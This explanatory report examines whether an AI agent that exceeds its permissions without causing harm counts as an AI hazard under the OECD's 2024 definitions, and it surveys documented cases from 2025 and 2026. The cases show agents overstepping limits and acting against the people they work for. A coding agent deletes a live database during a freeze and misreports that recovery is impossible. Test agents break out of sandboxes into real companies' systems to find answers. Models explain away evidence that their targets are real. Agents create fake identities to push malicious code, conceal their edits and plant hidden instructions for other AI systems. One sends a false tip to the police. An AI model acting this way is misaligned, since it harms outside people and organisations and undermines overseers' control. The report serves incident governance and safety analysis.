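# Does an AI agent that exceeds its permissions without causing harm count as an AI hazard under the OECD definitions?

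## What the OECD definitions say

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps using tools such as a web browser, a command line or an email account. Agents sometimes exceed the limits people set on them, often without causing harm. For example, an agent might delete files that nobody needed, or a safeguard might stop it in time. Anyone who keeps records of AI failures then has to decide whether to record the event and how to classify it.

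The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, published *Defining AI incidents and related terms* in May 2024. The paper defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system's development or use led to harm, and an AI hazard as one in which it could plausibly lead to harm. Whether it is a hazard when an agent exceeds its permissions without causing harm depends on how one reads a few sentences of the paper.

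### Authorship and status

Karine Perset and Luis Aranda of the OECD's staff wrote the paper, supervised by Audrey Plonk, deputy director of the organisation's science and technology directorate. An expert group on AI incidents and the OECD's Working Party on AI Governance discussed it at length before publication. The expert group's co-chairs came from the European Commission, the White House, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and the Jožef Stefan Institute in Slovenia. The working party includes national delegations and representatives of business, trade unions and civil society. The deliberations took over 18 months, according to *Name it to tame it*, an OECD post that introduced the definitions to a wider public. The Digital Policy Committee approved the text by written procedure, without a meeting, on 14 March 2024, and the OECD published it on 6 May.

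The definitions are still provisional despite that pedigree. Each one appears under a heading that begins "Draft definition", and Perset and Aranda call them working definitions in the commentary. They leave the question of how to judge seriousness for further discussion. They also leave each jurisdiction free "to determine the scope of AI incidents and hazards they wish to address", in the words of the OECD abstract. A government could therefore adopt the definition of an incident without the definition of a hazard and still be using the paper as intended.

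More than two years on, the draft definitions are nonetheless unchanged and still in use. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) uses the same definitions of incident and hazard in a standard form for reporting such events. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), which collects news reports and automatically labels the events, also applies the same wording, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. The OECD's *AI Incidents* page describes the monitor as a "reality check" on whether the definitions work in practice.

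### Four kinds of harm

An AI incident, for the OECD, is "an event, circumstance or series of events" in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction "directly or indirectly leads to" harm of a listed kind. The list has four entries:

- **Health.** Injury or harm to the health of a person or a group, which includes psychological harm.
- **Critical infrastructure.** Disruption of its management and operation. In some countries the term also takes in non-physical systems, such as the financial and electoral ones.
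- **Rights and legal obligations.** Violations of human rights, and failures to meet legal duties that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights. Damage to an individual's reputation belongs here.
- **Property, communities or the environment.** Property has a wide meaning, and financial loss counts as harm to it.

The OECD defines an AI hazard in almost the same words as an AI incident, except that the event "could plausibly lead to" an AI incident rather than leading to harm. The OECD does not specify how probable an incident must be to count as plausible, and much of the disagreement about agents is over how to interpret "plausibly".

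The OECD defines three further terms for more severe cases. The definition of a serious AI incident follows the wording of the European Union's AI Act and sets a higher threshold for each of the four harms. An AI disaster is more severe still, and the OECD adapted that concept from the United Nations and the Red Cross. Potential harm has only one higher grade, the serious AI hazard, which covers both possible serious incidents and possible disasters.

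| Term | Has harm occurred? | Which harm | Relation to the other terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI incident | Yes | Any of the four kinds | The general category for actual harm |
| Serious AI incident | Yes | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; serious violation of rights or of the legal duties that protect them; serious harm to property, communities or the environment | A subset of AI incidents |
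| AI disaster | Yes | Disruption of a community or society that may test or exceed its capacity to cope with its own resources | A subset of serious AI incidents |
| AI hazard | No, but it plausibly could | Any of the four kinds | The general category for potential harm; includes near misses |
| Serious AI hazard | No, but it plausibly could | Any harm that would make a serious AI incident or an AI disaster | A subset of AI hazards |

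Under the definitions in the table, disruption of infrastructure must be both serious and irreversible for an incident to count as serious, while harm to property only has to be serious. An ordinary AI incident has no minimum size. As the text is written, even a small financial loss is harm to property, though a jurisdiction may decide not to require reports of losses that small.

The labels can also overlap. Perset and colleagues designed a reporting form that lets people select more than one option for severity. An agent that destroys one unimportant file when it could as easily have destroyed thousands might therefore be reported as both an incident and a serious hazard.

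Other collections define incidents differently, which causes confusion when people compare them. The AI Incident Database (AIID), an independent public collection, defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" involving an AI system, so a near miss is an incident in the AIID but a hazard under the OECD definitions. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main definitions and lists the boundary between a realised incident and a near miss among the field's open problems.

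### Clarifications that bear on agents

The OECD adds a short list of "key clarifications" below every definition except that of an AI disaster. For AI agents, these clarifications matter nearly as much as the definitions.

The OECD describes near misses as events that "could have led" to an AI incident, and classes them as hazards for that reason. An event can therefore be a hazard even if it is over and caused no harm. This wording helps because "could plausibly lead to" refers to the future, and on its own could be read as excluding a breach that has already ended harmlessly.

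The OECD definition includes the word "circumstance", so a hazard does not have to be an event. The OECD explains that hazards can lie in elements of a system's design, training and operating context, as well as in AI models themselves, at any stage of the system's life. On this reading, an agent that can access a working administrator password might be a hazard before it does anything, and a record of the hazard would describe the agent's setup as much as its conduct.

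The clarifications also say that an event may arise from interactions between two or more AI systems, "including agentic AI systems". That phrase doesn't distinguish AI agents from agentic AI, but the OECD has since done so in *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* and a companion post, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*. It describes an AI agent as a system that perceives and acts on its environment with some autonomy, using tools as needed to reach its goals. Agentic AI generally means several such agents working together, over longer periods and with little supervision. Even if the clarification doesn't cover a single agent working alone at a command line, that agent still meets the OECD's general definition of an AI system, which covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs, including decisions, that can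 influence "physical or virtual environments".

The OECD counts financial harm, and reputational harm to organisations, as harm to property. This considerably widens the fourth category for agents in offices and software companies, where the likely damage is lost data, a wasted budget or an embarrassing email to a client. Such damage may count as a listed harm even if nobody is hurt and no infrastructure is disrupted.

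The OECD uses the phrase "series of events" to include smaller incidents that accumulate into a serious one, and it makes the same point about hazards. An operator might run an agent thousands of times a day, so behavior that is trivial in one run may not be trivial over a month. The OECD gives no rule for when to consider repeated events together.

Finally, an AI system can cause harm before its release. The OECD gives the example of training a model on proprietary information, which could infringe copyright long before the public sees the model. The word "development" therefore extends the definition to events before release, so an agent that misbehaves in a company's internal tests is not out of scope merely because no customer was using it.

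### Constraints and breaches

The OECD has no term for an agent that does more than its user allowed, so the terms for this must come from elsewhere. A constraint is a limit on what an agent may do, and it can be set by an explicit instruction, a technical restriction, or the evident scope of the task.

The simplest case is an agent that breaks an instruction, such as by editing a document when the user told it only to recommend changes. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a taxonomy of how delegation to agents goes wrong, includes a complaint like this from a user who wanted advice and got an edited deliverable.

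Technical restrictions are limits built into an agent's surroundings: access controls, permission settings, or a sandbox, which is a closed computing environment meant to keep the agent's actions from affecting outside systems. A barrier is good evidence of a limit, but its absence doesn't reliably show that an action is permitted. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, point out that being able to delete the files in a workspace does not give an agent permission to do so.

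The evident scope of the task is the least clear source, because nobody wrote it down. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang et al., 2026) treats an action as authorised if the user's request allows it "explicitly or implicitly", and notes that users rarely list what is off limits. One of its test scenarios is a casual request to tidy up a folder of five files. Two are plainly rubbish, and one is an old-looking backup that is the only copy of a set of live passwords. A careful agent removes the rubbish and asks about the rest, but three of the four agent products tested deleted the backup.

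The same study shows how much the source of a limit matters. Qu and colleagues ran paired versions of their scenarios on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, identical except for a passage that spelled out what the user had consented to. The agent overstepped in 17.1% of runs without the passage and in none with it. The counts in *Babysitting AI Agents* are consistent with this. It records 498 instances of agents acting outside a task's intended scope, compared with 88 of agents bypassing or disabling security controls and 52 of agents stepping out of their intended role. Agents seem to do worst with the limits they have to work out for themselves, which are also the limits a user and a developer could most easily disagree about afterwards.

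A breach is any action an agent takes outside its constraints, whatever its intent and whether or not harm follows. Zhang and colleagues give an example of a harmless breach, in which a user named Emily asks her agent which messages in her work inbox she could archive or delete. The agent gives her a list, but it also archives several threads and deletes a handful of messages without her authorisation. Emily checks and finds that the deleted messages were promotions, so she has lost nothing of value.

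Zhang and colleagues' experiments suggest that agents overstep their authorisation at similar rates whether or not doing so would cause direct harm. Agents overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs across 286 simulated tasks. In a controlled comparison, the rate was 17.9% where the unauthorised action would do direct harm and 20.8% where it would not. The study uses its own list of harms, which differs from the OECD's, so these figures are not rates of OECD incidents or hazards. But they do mean that counting only harmful cases will miss many breaches.

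Researchers differ on whether to count blocked attempts, which are breaches that a safeguard stopped before they touched anything outside the permitted scope. The formal definition in Qu and colleagues requires an action outside the authorised set that also changes something or reads from a sensitive location, so it excludes a failed deletion. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026), whose title uses "hazard" in the statistician's sense, treats attempt and effect separately. For each step of an agent's run, its model includes the probability that the agent tries something outside the sanctioned set and the probability that such an attempt takes effect. Their product is the chance of an out-of-scope effect at that step. The environment or the operator fixes the sanctioned set, and an action aimed outside it is an out-of-scope attempt "regardless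 of intent". One blocked attempt does not reduce the second probability to zero, since the next attempt may be different.

### Permission and intent

The OECD's definitions do not mention an AI system's permissions or intent, though some of the wording could suggest otherwise. The third category of harm includes "a breach of obligations under the applicable law", but this means failing to meet a legal duty, and an agent can ignore its user's wishes without breaching any legal duty. The clarifications on an AI system's "use" cover uses outside its intended purposes and misuse, "intentional or unintentional". Those purposes and intentions belong to people, and misuse counts whether or not the person intended it.

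An event can count as an AI incident or hazard without a breach of permissions, and a breach alone does not make it either one. An agent that wipes out a company's records while staying strictly within its permissions has produced an AI incident. If an agent defies a direct order and harms nobody, the event is a hazard only if harm could plausibly follow. Otherwise, the OECD has no term for it. At most, a breach may help an investigator judge what the agent could do next, and so whether harm is plausible. The investigator has to argue for that link, because it is not part of the definitions.

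This makes the event easier to classify. Emily and her software supplier could disagree about whether "suggest which messages to delete" allowed any deletion, but classifying the event doesn't require resolving that. It only requires knowing what happened and what it could have led to.

### A test in four questions

Put in order, the definitions amount to a short test for any event involving an agent.

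1. **Was an AI system's development, use or malfunction involved?** If not, the event is outside the scheme.
2. **Did a listed harm follow, directly or indirectly?** If so, the event is an AI incident.
3. **If not, could one plausibly follow?** If so, the event is an AI hazard. If not, it is neither, and AIM would label it "unrelated".
4. **Would that harm be serious?** If so, the hazard is a serious AI hazard. Where harm has already occurred, the same question separates a serious AI incident from an ordinary one.

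An AI agent's involvement is rarely hard to show. Perset and colleagues list six ways an AI system can be linked to an incident, including direct cause, contributing factor, human error and failure to comply with the law. They describe a direct cause as a malfunction or an erroneous output, which is a poor fit for an agent that competently does something nobody asked for. This matters little, because either use or development is enough to show involvement. An agent working for a customer is in use, and an agent in a laboratory is under development.

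Nobody lost anything when the agent deleted the folder of five files in the experiment, because the passwords were fake. On a real company's server, the same deletion would destroy the only copy of its live passwords, and the company would have to pay to restore access. That is harm to property, so the event would be an AI incident under the second question, whether or not anyone thought the agent was entitled to delete the folder.

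When the agent deleted promotional email from Emily's inbox, an AI system was in use, but none of the listed harms followed. Whether one plausibly could depends on whether the question is about those particular messages or the agent's behavior. Losing those messages was never going to matter to anybody, but an agent that deletes work email without asking might well delete a contract next month.

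## Cases of agents exceeding their limits in 2025 and 2026

Most of the well-documented cases of agents exceeding their limits come from tests that AI companies and evaluators ran themselves. Customers may well have seen more cases, but a company testing its own models keeps a log of what each agent did and can review it later. In several of these tests, agents reached real organisations and people, and in some tests nobody noticed for months.

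### A database deleted during a freeze

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had ordered a code freeze, which barred the agent from changing anything without permission, but it deleted the application's live database, including records on more than 1,200 executives and almost 1,200 companies. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent acknowledged the deletion and wrongly said the data could not be recovered. Lemkin restored the database from an earlier state. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the product would keep development databases separate from live ones.

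The only limit on the agent was Lemkin's instruction, with no technical control blocking its access to the data. In its table of publicly reported cases, *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* attributes the deletion to the permissions the agent held on a live resource.

### An escape that a researcher asked for

In April 2026, Anthropic published test results for Claude Mythos Preview in a document called a system card. In one test, a researcher put an early version of the model in a sandbox and told it to try to escape and to send a message if it succeeded. The model escaped and told the researcher by email. Without being asked, it also posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites.

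Escaping was the agent's task, so only the publication breached its constraints. Anthropic reported no harm from the posts.

Breaches seem to be rare in Anthropic's routine monitoring. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, hugobowne's notes on the system card, reports that getting around a restriction and giving extra permissions to helper agents the model had started each occurred in less than 0.01% of the model's responses. A heavily used model can still produce many breaches at that rate, which includes only those the monitoring caught.

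### The intrusion into Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Fortune (2026) reported that the models got out by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. They were taking a cybersecurity test at the time, and Willison (2026) interprets the break-in at Hugging Face as an attempt to find the answers.

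The limit was technical, and the agents also seem to have understood it. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and concluded that the agents "knew hacking Hugging Face was out of scope". About 1,200 agents used an improvised message board that OpenAI had not meant to provide, and about 700 took part in the intrusion.

In its technical report, OpenAI partly blames the test itself. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. In *A Competing-Hazards Systematization*, Mohamed Aly Bouke calculates from these figures that a never-solved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. OpenAI also cites the models' persistence over long tasks and the messages they sent one another.

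Sources disagree on when the intrusion happened. Bouke places it in May 2026 and its disclosure in July. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* puts it at about the same time as an event of 18 July. The same story reports that a non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, has sued OpenAI over the intrusion. An OpenAI spokesperson called the intrusion "a serious incident" but said the lawsuit had no merit.

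### Anthropic's intrusions into four organisations

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look through its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, reports a review of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of those runs, models had entered the real systems of outside organisations, three in total. The earliest intrusions dated from April.

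All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to the prompt, the model was in a simulation without internet access. This was false because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that built the tests. The prompt also set no limits on where to look for the data and did not instruct the model to stay inside the simulation, which makes the constraint harder to state than in the Replit case. The task was to attack a system, and the evident limit was that the system should be fictional.

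The three models involved behaved differently as evidence grew that their targets were real:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. Over four runs it extracted login credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In every run its written reasoning eventually recognised that the system was real, and in none did it stop for that reason. Anthropic considers this the most serious impact of the three.
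- **Claude Mythos 5** published a booby-trapped software package on a public registry. The package stayed up for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model collected and used to get further into that company's systems. Early in the run, the model's reasoning said that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then settled on the view that the internet it could see was staged.
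- **An unreleased research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It later concluded that the company was real and unconnected with the exercise, and stopped.

Anthropic began its review on 23 July, found all three cases by the following day and notified the affected organisations on 27 July. The two it had managed to reach by the time of publication had not noticed anything.

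The first review had missed a separate batch of transcripts, and a wider scan later found a fourth case, from January 2026, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'* reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally broke its own target, which made the exercise impossible. It tried eight times to leave the task, but the test setup did not let it. It then found a machine belonging to an outside party, gained administrator access, viewed one person's personal information and changed some of the system's settings. Anthropic said it was less concerned about this case than about the other three because the model had tried to stop first.

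Anthropic has changed its explanation of the cases. In July it described them as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning a failure to give the model the right goals. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), dated 31 August, still blamed poor operational security but added two problems with the models: motivated reasoning, in which a model explains away evidence that its surroundings are real, and a willingness to take harmful actions for the sake of a narrow task. The company also asked outside testers to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of descriptions ("You do not have internet access"). This change is sensible, and it amounts to an admission that the original prompts did not state the most important limit.

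### AISI's test on the open internet

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced AI models. Unlike in Anthropic's case, AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, because it wanted to measure what they could do under the conditions a capable human attacker would have. It had also switched off the filters that developers normally use to block dangerous hacking. The agents had to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network and were free to download the tools they needed.

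AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents took 19 actions outside the scope of the test, directed at real people and organisations. Seventeen of the actions came from Mythos 5 and two from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a publicly used open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and created fake identities to press one of them to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Agents also sent files and messages to real people and planted hidden instructions for other AI systems. One left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge.

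AISI had never told the agents to stay off the open internet for other purposes, or to leave real people alone. It had assumed that models with alignment training did not need telling. The limit was therefore implied by the scope of the task, though few readers of the report would dispute where that scope ended. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe wrongly that no solution existed within scope. AISI acknowledges that this explains only part of the behavior, because agents also overstepped in runs where they had everything they needed.

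On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security staff noticed that data was leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended every run and isolated the machines, but the activity had already gone on for about three days. The alert came from general-purpose monitoring, and nothing was monitoring the test itself as it ran.

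AISI found no resulting harm in the outside world, though it says some actions had a limited effect "in contained circumstances". A human maintainer refused the malicious code. A member of the public suspected a file and opened it in a purpose-built isolated environment. AISI writes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on somebody's vigilance. It assessed each action's potential to cause harm. GitHub, which hosted much of the activity, confirmed that some of it broke its terms of service.

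Mythos 5 committed a breach in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five, compared with one in 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates cannot be assumed to hold in other settings, because AISI had removed the usual filters and the runs were not independent. Later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind. One agent took most of the 19 actions in a single sustained effort. AISI cannot yet say how likely such behavior is elsewhere, or when the agent understood that it was acting on real people.

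### A false tip, a real form and an agreement

The cases Anthropic disclosed on 9 October 2026 are much smaller. By then it had extended its search from hacking tests to a wide range of tests and internal work in which Claude could have reached the internet. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) groups the cases into four kinds of behavior: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, getting around restrictions on data, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool. Anthropic says they all had minimal real-world impact.

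In the best-known case, on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. One page, PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, belonged to the Philadelphia police and asked the public for information about an unsolved killing. The model filled in the form, writing that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description near the scene, and left the name and contact fields empty, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*.

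Anthropic had instructed the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive. The Pulse of NH reports that the instructions did not rule out submitting forms. The tip therefore broke an explicit instruction only if a false witness statement counts as "destructive". It is easier to argue that the tip exceeded the evident scope of the task, because someone who asks for example tasks on web pages does not want false evidence sent to the police and would hardly think to forbid it. Anthropic's view is that the model was producing sample content and was not trying to mislead anyone.

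The tip never reached a detective. The police told the Associated Press that the site's records show it was marked as spam (*Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website*, Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, 2026). The police have not explained why, so it is hard to know whether a slightly different tip would have got through. Investigators found no sign that the model had entered their systems or compromised their data.

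Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 October. The police had not known about it, and their statement called the delay "unacceptable". That criticism seems fair, because a false lead can mislead investigators while a murder case is open, and nobody could have withdrawn this one for ten weeks.

In the second case, Anthropic asked a model to fill in a practice version of a government form. The model could not use that version, so it found the real website and submitted the form there. The company did not name the agency, but a State Department official has confirmed that one of Anthropic's models submitted 20 applications for temporary visas. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026) connects the two accounts, which is a reasonable but unconfirmed inference. The Associated Press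 describes the limit slightly differently, saying that the model submitted forms on a government site when it should have stopped before submitting them.

The model submitted one visa application in May 2026 and 19 in August 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). The department processed none of them, and nobody hacked its systems. PJ Media dates the 19 applications to August 2025, which looks like a mistake.

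In the third case, an agent accepted a data-use agreement on its operator's behalf, although that decision was the operator's to make. No system failed, and no outsider received false information.

The same report describes two related cases involving access to data. In one, Mythos 5 was trying to identify the place in a photograph. It could not use a government property map as a person would, so it went directly to the map's server for the data. In the other, it obtained data from a state agency's website without paying the fee charged to visitors. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* covers both cases, but its headline considerably overstates what happened.

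A new White House unit for AI oversight, the Super Intelligence Force, described the October cases as "unauthorised and fraudulent use of government and other systems", while Anthropic emphasised how little had come of them. These descriptions are compatible, because the unit was describing what the models did and Anthropic was describing what followed. The unit also told AI companies that they must notify affected parties of such events. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

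### An audit of 22 cases

A few prominent cases cannot show what is typical. The closest to a systematic collection is the audit in Bouke's *A Competing-Hazards Systematization* (October 2026), which covers events made public between January 2025 and 26 September 2026.

To qualify, an event had to involve a language-model agent that acted through tools and "produced or attempted" an effect outside the scope its operator had approved, whether in ordinary use, an evaluation or an internal test. It also needed a primary source, meaning a report by the developer or evaluator, a government or safety institute, or a regulator. Press coverage counted only for dates and context. Bouke calls the qualifying events incidents, but harm is not one of the criteria, so the word here means something close to a breach rather than an AI incident in the OECD's sense.

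Twenty-two events met the rule, and in 20 of them the agent had an effect outside the permitted scope. The other two were experiments whose effects stayed inside the sandbox. In one, the research group Palisade studied models that resist being shut down. In the other, described in Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude 4, a model in a simulated setting contacted regulators and the media about its operator.

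| Setting | Events |
|---|---|
| Evaluation | 12 |
| Internal test | 6 |
| Training or evaluation environment that reached public services | 3 |
| Ordinary use | 1 |

Only one of these events, the Replit deletion, comes from ordinary use. Agents may exceed their limits outside laboratories more often than this suggests, because the rule requires an official report. Most customers whose agent deletes the wrong thing will complain to the supplier, post about it, or do nothing, and the companies that publish such reports mostly write about their own tests.

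The figure of 20 out of 22 also needs care, because it comes from reports written after something had happened. Bouke points out that these reports omit how many earlier attempts a barrier stopped, so the figure does not measure how often agents succeed when they try to leave their permitted scope. Blocked attempts are common in experiments that record them. In *Permission Denied*, a 2026 benchmark by Davidovich and colleagues, agents under a strict policy ran into a block in 33% of 2,051 trials. When such events happen in a company's own systems, they almost never become public.

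The audit shows fairly clearly how much the agents' surroundings contributed. In 19 of the 22 events, a supposedly isolated environment had an open route to the internet, sometimes along with another weakness such as an exposed password. According to 13 of the reports, the agent carried on when it could have stopped or asked for help. In at least six events, the agent could not complete its task within its permitted scope, and in nine others the reports leave it unclear whether it could.

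The extraction rests mainly on one person's reading. A second reader, without seeing the first set of answers, reviewed all 22 events on three questions. The two readers agreed on 86% of events about whether several agents had coordinated, on 77% about whether the agent had stopped, and on only 55% about whether the task was possible within scope. The second reader did not review whether the effect fell outside the permitted scope, so the figure of 20 was not checked in this way. It is probably right for most of the events, since the developer itself reported that the effect was out of scope. Bouke read four of the 22 primary sources only as quoted in other publications.

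The collection is also incomplete, and Bouke does not claim otherwise. It ends before Anthropic's October disclosures, so it omits the false tip and the government forms. It also leaves out the Mythos Preview case, although a developer's system card describes it and the unrequested publication seems to fit the rule. Such events can take months to become public. In another entry, an OpenAI agent reached an Australian government statistics portal on 18 June 2026, OpenAI detected the access on 11 August, and the public heard on 24 September.

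The totals are hard to interpret without knowing what each collection counts as one event. Bouke lists Anthropic's first three intrusions in separate rows but puts all 19 of AISI's unsanctioned actions in one row. AIM, the OECD's monitor, covers the same three Anthropic intrusions in a single entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). Comparing totals from different collections without checking how each counts events could therefore lead to wrong conclusions about a trend.

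### The cases in brief

| Case | Limit on the agent | Effect outside the limit | Consequences found | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit's coding agent, July 2025 | Instruction to change nothing during a freeze | Deleted a live database | Data unavailable until the user restored it | The user questioned the agent |
| Claude Mythos Preview, disclosed April 2026 | Task of escaping a sandbox and reporting back, with no request to publish | Posted details of the escape on public websites | None reported | Anthropic's system card |
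| OpenAI's test agents and Hugging Face, disclosed July 2026 | Isolated test environment | Entered Hugging Face's production systems | Unauthorised access; a lawsuit followed | OpenAI's disclosure |
| Claude models and three organisations, from April 2026 | Fictional targets; prompt said there was no internet access | Entered real systems; published a malicious package | Credentials taken, live data reached, package run on 15 systems | Anthropic's review of transcripts in July |
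| Claude Opus 4.6 and a fourth organisation, January 2026 | As above | Entered an outside party's machine | One person's information viewed, settings changed | A wider review of transcripts |
| AISI's test, 25 to 28 July 2026 | Evident scope of a simulated challenge, with internet access allowed for tools | 19 actions aimed at real people and organisations | No resulting harm found; some limited effects | Alert about unusual traffic |
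| False tip to Philadelphia police, 18 July 2026 | Ban on destructive submissions; evident scope of the task | Sent a made-up witness statement | Marked as spam; no investigator received it | Anthropic's review of transcripts, 72 days later |
| Government form, disclosed October 2026 | Practice version only | Submitted a real form | Minimal, according to Anthropic; if these were the visa forms, the State Department processed none | Anthropic's review of transcripts |
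| Data-use agreement, disclosed October 2026 | No authority to consent for the operator | Accepted the agreement | Minimal, according to Anthropic | Anthropic's October report |

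## The view that a breach without harm is an AI hazard

On the most natural reading of the OECD paper, a breach that caused no harm is still an AI hazard if it could plausibly have led to harm. How likely the harm must be is a separate dispute.

### The argument from the text

The OECD requires only potential harm for a hazard, so a harmless breach can be one even though it is not an incident.

A breach also fits the definition's requirement that a hazard be an event, a series of events or a circumstance. An agent's single unauthorised submission is an event, a month of small oversteps is a series of events, and a permission that somebody set too wide is a circumstance. Anyone who denies that a breach is a hazard therefore has to argue that none of the listed harms could plausibly follow.

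Because the OECD counts near misses as hazards, a breach can qualify if it could have caused harm or if it still could. The false tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to the Philadelphia police qualifies on the first ground, because it could have sent detectives after the wrong person had the site not marked it as spam. The data-use agreement that another agent accepted fits the second ground more easily, because the operator might later break terms it never chose to accept.

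The range of severity described in the OECD's annex also favours this reading. It runs from "inconsequential hazards" to human deaths, so a breach can be a hazard even if little was at stake, although harm still has to be plausible.

Ortega (2025), though critical of the definitions, also reads them this way. In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega compared the OECD's definition of a serious AI hazard with US reporting rules for nuclear power, aviation and biological research, and credited it with covering near misses and other precursors of harm. Ortega's main complaint was that "could plausibly" gives a company no clear procedure for deciding what to report. That complaint concerns the threshold and does not challenge the inclusion of near misses.

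### The argument from purpose

The OECD wants countries to share terms for AI failures so that they can learn from one another and prevent repeats. Terms that covered only actual harm would serve that aim badly, because countries could learn from a failure only after it had caused harm.

In *AI Incidents: Key Components for a Mandatory Reporting Regime* (Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, 2025), Dixon and Frase point out that near misses differ from incidents only in their outcome, so they can reveal a new kind of risk early. Near misses can also show what prevented the harm, which is hard to learn from events where harm occurred.

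Industries with a longer history of accidents already track events that caused no harm. Ortega describes a US nuclear operator that had to notify its regulator in 2024 because a secondary containment facility had been out of action for eight hours, although nothing suggested that the reactor core would melt. US rules on genetic engineering research require a report when an organism escapes containment, even if nobody came close to falling ill. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) adds civil aviation, where international rules require no-blame investigations of near misses, and banking, where the Basel II framework treats near-miss data as an input to risk management. Sidhu and colleagues say that AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

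AISI's test on the open internet is a good example of how much an organization can learn from a near miss. Although AISI found no resulting harm, it is adding finer controls on what its simulated networks can reach, monitoring that can flag or block an out-of-scope action as it happens, and checks that agents can solve each task by the intended route. It is also auditing past evaluations for similar behavior that nobody noticed. AISI admits that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved.

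The argument from purpose shows that near misses should be recorded, but not that they should be classified as hazards. Dixon and Frase use the same reasoning to group near misses with incidents.

### The AISI case in four steps

The four-question test gives a fairly clear result for the AISI case.

The breach meets the requirement that an AI system's development, use or malfunction be involved, because AISI was using the agents in an evaluation and the agents took the actions themselves. The developers' filters were off, which is unusual, but the definition has no exception for unusual conditions.

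None of the harms the OECD lists followed, unless deceiving a maintainer or taking up a stranger's time is a harm in itself. AISI found no resulting harm. The agents did break GitHub's terms of service, but those terms are a contract, and the OECD's third category covers only legal duties that protect certain rights.

One of the harms the OECD lists could plausibly have followed. Malicious code in a public software project can reach anyone who installs the software, and stolen data or damaged systems would be harm to property. A human reviewer rather than a technical barrier stopped the code, so it is hard to call the harm implausible. The event is a near miss, which the OECD classes as a hazard.

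How serious that harm would have been depends on what the code would have done and how many people use the project. If the harm would have been serious, the event could count as a serious AI hazard, but it would be a hazard either way.

The result is less clear for each of the 19 actions on its own. A public message offering to work with other agents harms nobody by itself and might fail the third question. But AISI says the actions were not separate incidents and clustered into a few connected behaviors, so "series of events" seems the right description, and one record can cover them all.

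AISI calls what happened a "serious incident". In the OECD's terms it is a hazard, which sounds milder. The two labels don't conflict, because AISI was using "incident" as security staff do, to mean an event that requires a response.

### How near misses became hazards

The OECD's experts at first treated near misses as separate from hazards. *Stocktaking for the Development of an AI Incident Definition* (Perset, Aranda and colleagues, 2023) surveyed how existing standards and laws define such terms and recorded the experts' early drafts. One draft had four levels, from least to most severe: hazard, near miss, incident and severe incident. In its self-driving car examples, a car model on sale with known defects was a hazard, a car that failed to stop at an intersection but hurt nobody was a near miss, and a car that caused harm was an incident.

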